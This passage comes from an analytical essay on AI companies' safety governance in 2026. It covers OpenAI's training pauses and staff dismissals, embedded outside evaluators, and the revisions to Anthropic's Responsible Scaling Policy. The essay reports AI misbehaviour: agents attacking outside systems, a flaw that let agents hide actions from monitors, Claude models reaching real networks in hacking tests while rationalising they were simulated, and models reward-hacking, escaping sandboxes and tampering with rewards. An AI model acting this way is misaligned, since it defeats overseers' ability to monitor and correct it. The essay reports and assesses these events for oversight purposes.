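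The less generous reading is that OpenAI acted only in response to public failures. Complaints about security had circulated for years before it reassigned so many engineers, and it extended its monitoring to all training with tools only after agents had attacked outside companies. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, took this view when he resigned in October 2026. He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports. He argued that a company that improves its precautions in response to problems is certain to fail sometimes, and that the failures grow as its systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues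 to improve its safety measures.

Both pauses that stopped training across several models followed failures, which supports Robinson, but "only public failures" is too strong. OpenAI's own monitors caught the September breach, and neither the 7 August decision nor the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra followed a breach by the model concerned.

It is less clear whether OpenAI would have made those two decisions in a quieter year. Both came within ten weeks of the July incident, when journalists, politicians and its own staff were watching closely. In 2025 a threshold led the company to add safeguards, but it is not known to have halted any work. The first halt it attributed to a threshold came less than three weeks after it disclosed the break-in. The most likely explanation is that the framework set out what OpenAI should do and the incident made it willing to accept the consequences.

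There is less evidence that staff letters influenced the pauses. None of OpenAI's posts about the pauses mentions "Pacing the Frontier", and its signatories had asked for government tools rather than an immediate halt. Safety employees had more effect through their ordinary work, by writing the framework, running the tests and helping to investigate what the agents had done.

### Three dismissals and four outside assessors

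Soon afterwards, OpenAI dismissed three of those employees, Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. It said on 1 October that it had done so because they mishandled sensitive information. All three had recently been posting about AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Balesni had put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

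Korbak and Balesni had been trying to preserve developers' ability to monitor a model's chain of thought. They feared that companies would adopt faster designs in which models write out less of their reasoning. Balesni had helped draft a proposal for companies to agree not to build such systems, and had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact with METR, an independent group that investigated the July incident.

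The two sides disagree about why the three researchers lost their jobs. OpenAI suspected them of passing secrets about its model designs to an outside safety researcher, and investigators found disappearing messages on some of their phones, according to The Wall Street Journal's account, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The researchers deny leaking anything. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they followed the working norms of the time and that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI answered on 9 October that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026).

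Outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were justified without the evidence from the investigation. A company is entitled to protect its designs, and a researcher who is sincere about safety can still be careless with secrets. But even if OpenAI was right, the dismissals could discourage other staff, because it has not said exactly what the three did. Employees who do not know what they are allowed to share will probably tell outside evaluators less than they could.

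On 22 October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

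In September Altman promised to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups can examine unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

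*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the terms of Apollo's access to OpenAI. Six people will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may black out confidential details, but it may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something that it cannot verify independently, Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

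## Anthropic, a company founded on concern about AI risk

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. Several of them had led the training of GPT-3, one of the first modern large language models. The founders thought AI might become catastrophically dangerous, and they decided to build it themselves, more carefully. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, although he worried about adding another competitor.

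### The case for working at the frontier

Anthropic set out its reasoning in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The most serious problems may appear only in systems with nearly human abilities, so people who work with smaller models could not study them. Some safety methods also work only with large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. If large models are very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from experiments on them. Anthropic also wanted to put new safety methods into real products quickly, and it later wrote that it had hoped to influence other companies and the law.

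The founders did not claim to know how hard it would be to make AI safe. If it was moderately hard, Anthropic would look for safer ways to train models. If it was impossible, the company would gather evidence of that and raise the alarm. It warned that the worst case might look like the best case until very powerful systems existed.

Anthropic admitted that its research might bring dangerous technology closer. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Tallinn later praised this delay, which was a commercial sacrifice because OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and took the early lead in a huge market. Anthropic held Claude back only while releasing it would have advanced the frontier, and began to release it once the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed.

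In *Anthropic*, a note on the company's founding statement, the independent researcher Matuschak objects that the statement ignores incentives. The founders, funders and employees would all gain from going faster, and he thinks any claim that they will hold back needs a long justification. His objection is stronger now that Anthropic (2026) has announced raising $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Matuschak also asks why other companies would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Some did, as the spread of its safety policy shows.

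### Hiring, a trust and a written policy

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its worries about speeding up AI guided its hiring and governance. Hiring people who are already concerned is quicker than persuading others, but it mostly moves concern from one company to another rather than spreading it, as when Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic. Shared concern may not be enough in a crisis, because employees also share an interest in the company's success.

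The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to provide a check independent of the staff. Its members hold no shares in Anthropic, and it appoints some of the company's directors. But its role in decisions about catastrophic risk is limited. The board must consult the Trust before changing the safety policy but does not need its consent. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The assessment needs approval from the board and the Trust only if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

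OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss the chief executive and still lost when the staff turned against them. Nobody has yet tested Anthropic's Trust in a comparable dispute.

The written policy also lets staff report possible breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements that would stop people from raising safety concerns. OpenAI dropped similar restrictions only after former employees made them public.

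### What the promise to pause required

Anthropic (2023) published the first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It covered catastrophes directly caused by an AI model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. Models at the time were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help.

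Each level required stricter security and stricter checks on how people used the model. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay a release whenever it could build more capable models before it could meet these requirements.

Anthropic would test a model every three months, and each time its effective computing power grew fourfold, to catch it before it reached the next level. (Effective computing power counts better training methods as if they were extra computers.) It designed the tests to give a warning while the model was still a sixfold increase in that power away from the dangerous level. Because the next test would come after at most a fourfold increase, a model that narrowly avoided a warning would still be short of that level when it was tested again.

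If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the warning was premature. If the warning was not premature, training could resume only after the company had defined the next level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already reached the next level, staff would lock it down and executives would consider deleting it. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop training.

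The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition did not qualify. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it would not be acceptable for its own models to pose the same risk.

Anthropic is not known to have paused under this rule, but the policy did affect its products. Anthropic says the level 3 requirements pushed it to develop classifiers, programs that read requests and answers and block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons. It turned on the level 3 safeguards in May 2025, although it was unsure whether its models had passed the threshold. This is the company's own account, but customers do encounter the filters.

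It was also incomplete. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August 2026 that its classifiers had not covered these chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The 2023 policy had said that automated detection at level 3 would also apply to use inside Anthropic, but the threshold did not ensure that the safeguard ran everywhere it should.

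### Version 3.0

Anthropic had already weakened the promise before dropping it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the second version, of October 2024, widened the emergency exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Yet in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still introduced the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards, so a reader could easily miss how conditional the commitment had become.

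On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 removed it. Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on what all developers do. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The company also had practical reasons. It had expected the thresholds to produce clear moments of alarm that would persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, Anthropic found that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but these results did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. American politics had also turned towards competition and growth. Some of the security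 measures that higher levels might require seemed impossible for one company, and Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found protection against the most capable state hackers was not currently achievable.

The old rule may also have discouraged honesty. Williams and Freund explain that admitting a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt very costly measures or stop work, so the company had a reason to conclude that the model had not crossed it.

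In place of the single set of promises, Anthropic now publishes one list of precautions that it will take whatever others do and another that it recommends for the whole industry. It kept its level 3 protections on the first list. Stronger defences against theft by hostile states are on the second. It still promises to delay its work in some circumstances, which depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
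|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

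The working definition of "highly capable" is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Even for such a model, none of these promises requires a delay when competitors are close and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for the change, and it is also the situation in which a pause would hurt the company most.

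The company added two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that many departments must work on together, and Anthropic will grade its own progress. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that a safety researcher would need to judge its conclusions.

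Williams and Freund initially disliked the new policy but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They still think a pause would have been a credible sign of serious danger, and that a report in which Anthropic admits high risk and justifies going ahead would attract much less attention.

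Their argument for candour is reasonable, but it also supports much of the case against voluntary rules. Anthropic described the level 3 safeguards as manageable, and it put them in place. It changed the policy when it foresaw requirements that might stop its work for a long time, before they could apply. In the same week, it was refusing the Pentagon's terms for military use of its models, so it was evidently willing to lose business over how a customer used them, though not to commit itself to stop building them.

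Revisions have since become frequent. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4, the fourth update in less than five months.

### Did other developers copy the policy?

Anthropic hoped in 2023 that its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with a similar Frontier Safety Framework. Later that month, at a government summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish such frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

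By early 2026, Williams and Freund counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with similar frameworks, so at least four of the original signatories had apparently not published one. California, New York and the European Union have also put the idea into law. They now require some developers to explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, which is less demanding than requiring them to stop.

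Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, and Williams and Freund believe that many others modelled theirs on it. But in its announcement, Anthropic (2023) credited ARC Evals, the evaluation group now called METR, with originating and leading the work that inspired its approach. METR was also promoting the idea of such policies to other developers.

Governments were also pushing for safety policies. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for such policies and called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of its own policy. The White House had obtained safety promises from several AI companies in July 2023. OpenAI and Google might therefore have written frameworks within a year or two even if Anthropic had not. Anthropic probably helped by providing a working example early and showing competitors that adopting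 a framework need not hurt sales.

Loopholes may spread in the same way. Anthropic widened its exception for reckless competitors in October 2024, and OpenAI added a similar one six months later. OpenAI may not have been copying Anthropic, since both companies faced the same competition. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will weaken their commitments as version 3.0 did, without adding its new reports. But in August 2026, less than six months after Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause, OpenAI still treated a threshold as a reason to halt some work on Astra. Anthropic's abandonment of that promise is also hard to reconcile with the commitments it signed in Seoul.

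### Security work and paused training in 2026

The best evidence of disruptive changes at Anthropic is its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026. In early April the company's security team began strengthening its defences, because Anthropic's new Mythos models were attractive targets for theft and its staff were using far more autonomous agents. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers left model training to help, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

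The company also found problems in its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks it uses to train models. Some tasks rewarded cheating. In February, after noticing that a Mythos model was trying to impress imaginary reviewers, Anthropic threw away three days of training and corrected the tasks. By spring, staff were creating tasks faster than others could check them. In April the company froze changes to the environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for repair.

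Anthropic did all this before any public incident forced it to, and delaying product features for months is expensive for a company with close competitors. It also had self-interested reasons to do the work, since a stolen model could help competitors and a model that has learned to cheat is a worse product. The account is the company's own and appeared only after an embarrassing summer, but it describes more staff being diverted than any written threshold is known to have diverted at Anthropic.

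The spring effort missed one weakness. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during hacking tests run by an outside partner. The models had been told they were offline, but a setup mistake had left them connected to the internet. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out that the first incident took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter also quotes Anthropic's finding that one model recognised that its next step would be an attack if the environment were real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.

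Anthropic then stopped hacking evaluations of unreleased models by outside groups and briefly stopped its own. It also paused the riskier training environments for several weeks. During that pause, engineers built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape from a test and alerts a person. By the end of August the evaluations and most training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed review. As at OpenAI, the pauses followed failures and lasted weeks.

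To find out how much the faulty tasks mattered, the company trained a model on 80 environments that previous models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulations, this model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. Anthropic's released models behaved much less badly in the same tests. The result supports the company's claim that its spring repairs reduced the danger, but Anthropic admitted in September that its pre-release audits had given it no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

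The August Risk Report raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web. The report also disclosed the gap in the biological-weapons filters. Anthropic could have avoided publishing such unfavorable facts under its earlier policies, so the new reporting rules have had some effect.

### Evaluators inside the company, and grades from outside

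On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Six days later Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that its first partner would be Accenture, a consulting firm. Accenture would test models and their safeguards, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

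Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out the obvious problem, which the company had acknowledged. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better but that no such system existed. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a general interest in concluding that AI is safe to use.

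METR's role, which Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is a stronger check. METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Six of its staff have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). They can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model design, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*).

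Unlike INPO's visiting inspectors, these evaluators stay in the building. They may also work with other AI companies, so Anthropic limits what they learn about model design to prevent leaks. Anthropic invited them, and no regulator requires it to keep them. METR also helped develop the idea behind the Responsible Scaling Policy, so it is partly assessing the results of its own advice. A good early test of METR's independence would be whether it publishes something Anthropic would have preferred to keep quiet.

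People without such access have to rely mostly on documents. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asks a panel of AI specialists to grade leading companies using public information and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the summer 2025 edition, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that could threaten humanity's existence. Tallinn co-founded the institute and invested in Anthropic, although the panel sets the grades.

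An index like this can show whether a company has published thresholds, paid for outside tests or protected employees who speak up, and it can embarrass a company that has done none of these. It shows much less about safety culture, such as how staff behave near a deadline. A panel reading published policies in 2025 could not have known that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for part of its work. Grades based on documents also favour companies that write a lot. INPO's inspectors spent weeks inside Davis-Besse and still did not prevent the hole in its reactor, so even the new evaluators will need to look beyond good records.

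### Has concern about AI made the race worse?

Anthropic's history is central to an objection against much of the effort to spread concern about AI. The argument has four premises:

1. People who feared powerful AI founded or funded several of the companies now closest to building it.
2. Those companies advanced the technology sooner than others would have.
3. With more companies near the frontier, each has less time for precautions.
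4. The added danger is greater than the reduction in danger from the companies' safety work.

If all four are true, the concern has made a catastrophe more likely.

There is little doubt that concern about AI risk motivated the founders. DeepMind's founders wanted safety conditions in their sale to Google, OpenAI warned of a race in its charter, and Anthropic's founders thought OpenAI's approach was not good enough.

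The claim that Anthropic's founders sped up AI development is strongest for the years before the company existed. According to Anthropic, several of them showed in 2019 that models improve predictably with more computing power and data, and they led the work on GPT-3 partly for that reason. This work gave every wealthy technology company a reason to build larger models. Google had the researchers and computers to make the same discovery, so the founders may have brought the race forward by only a year or two. Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back from release in 2022 tended to slow the race.

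Anthropic's explanation for version 3.0 supports the claim about competition. Anthropic said it could not promise to stop alone because others might continue. Its competitors can give the same reason for not stopping, since Anthropic might continue. Although Anthropic was founded to make AI safer, by 2026 it was adding to the pressure on Google.

It is hard to judge whether the harm outweighs the benefit, more so than any other part of the question. Anthropic's defenders can argue that powerful AI was coming anyway, and that if worried people had stayed away, only less worried people would have built it. They can point to the safety research, the first scaling policy and the laws that drew on it. They can also argue that a leading developer's warnings carry more weight with governments than those of outsiders, much as Adamala's warnings about mirror cells did. The comparison is imperfect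 because Adamala gave up her own work on mirror cells, while Anthropic still develops AI.

The reply depends on Anthropic behaving differently from the company that would have taken its place. Its security work in spring 2026 and its refusal of the Pentagon's terms suggest that it sometimes does. It is harder to know what Anthropic's founders would have achieved by staying at OpenAI. They might have strengthened the group arguing for caution before the disputes of 2023 and 2024. They might equally have lost those arguments, as Leike did, and helped build OpenAI's models in the meantime.

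The benefit may also depend on whether developers can agree to slow down together. In August 2026 Anthropic called for a lawful and verifiable way to do this as soon as possible, after some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier". Three or four careful companies at the frontier might reach such an agreement more easily than the same number of indifferent ones, but without an agreement, each additional careful company still adds to the competition.
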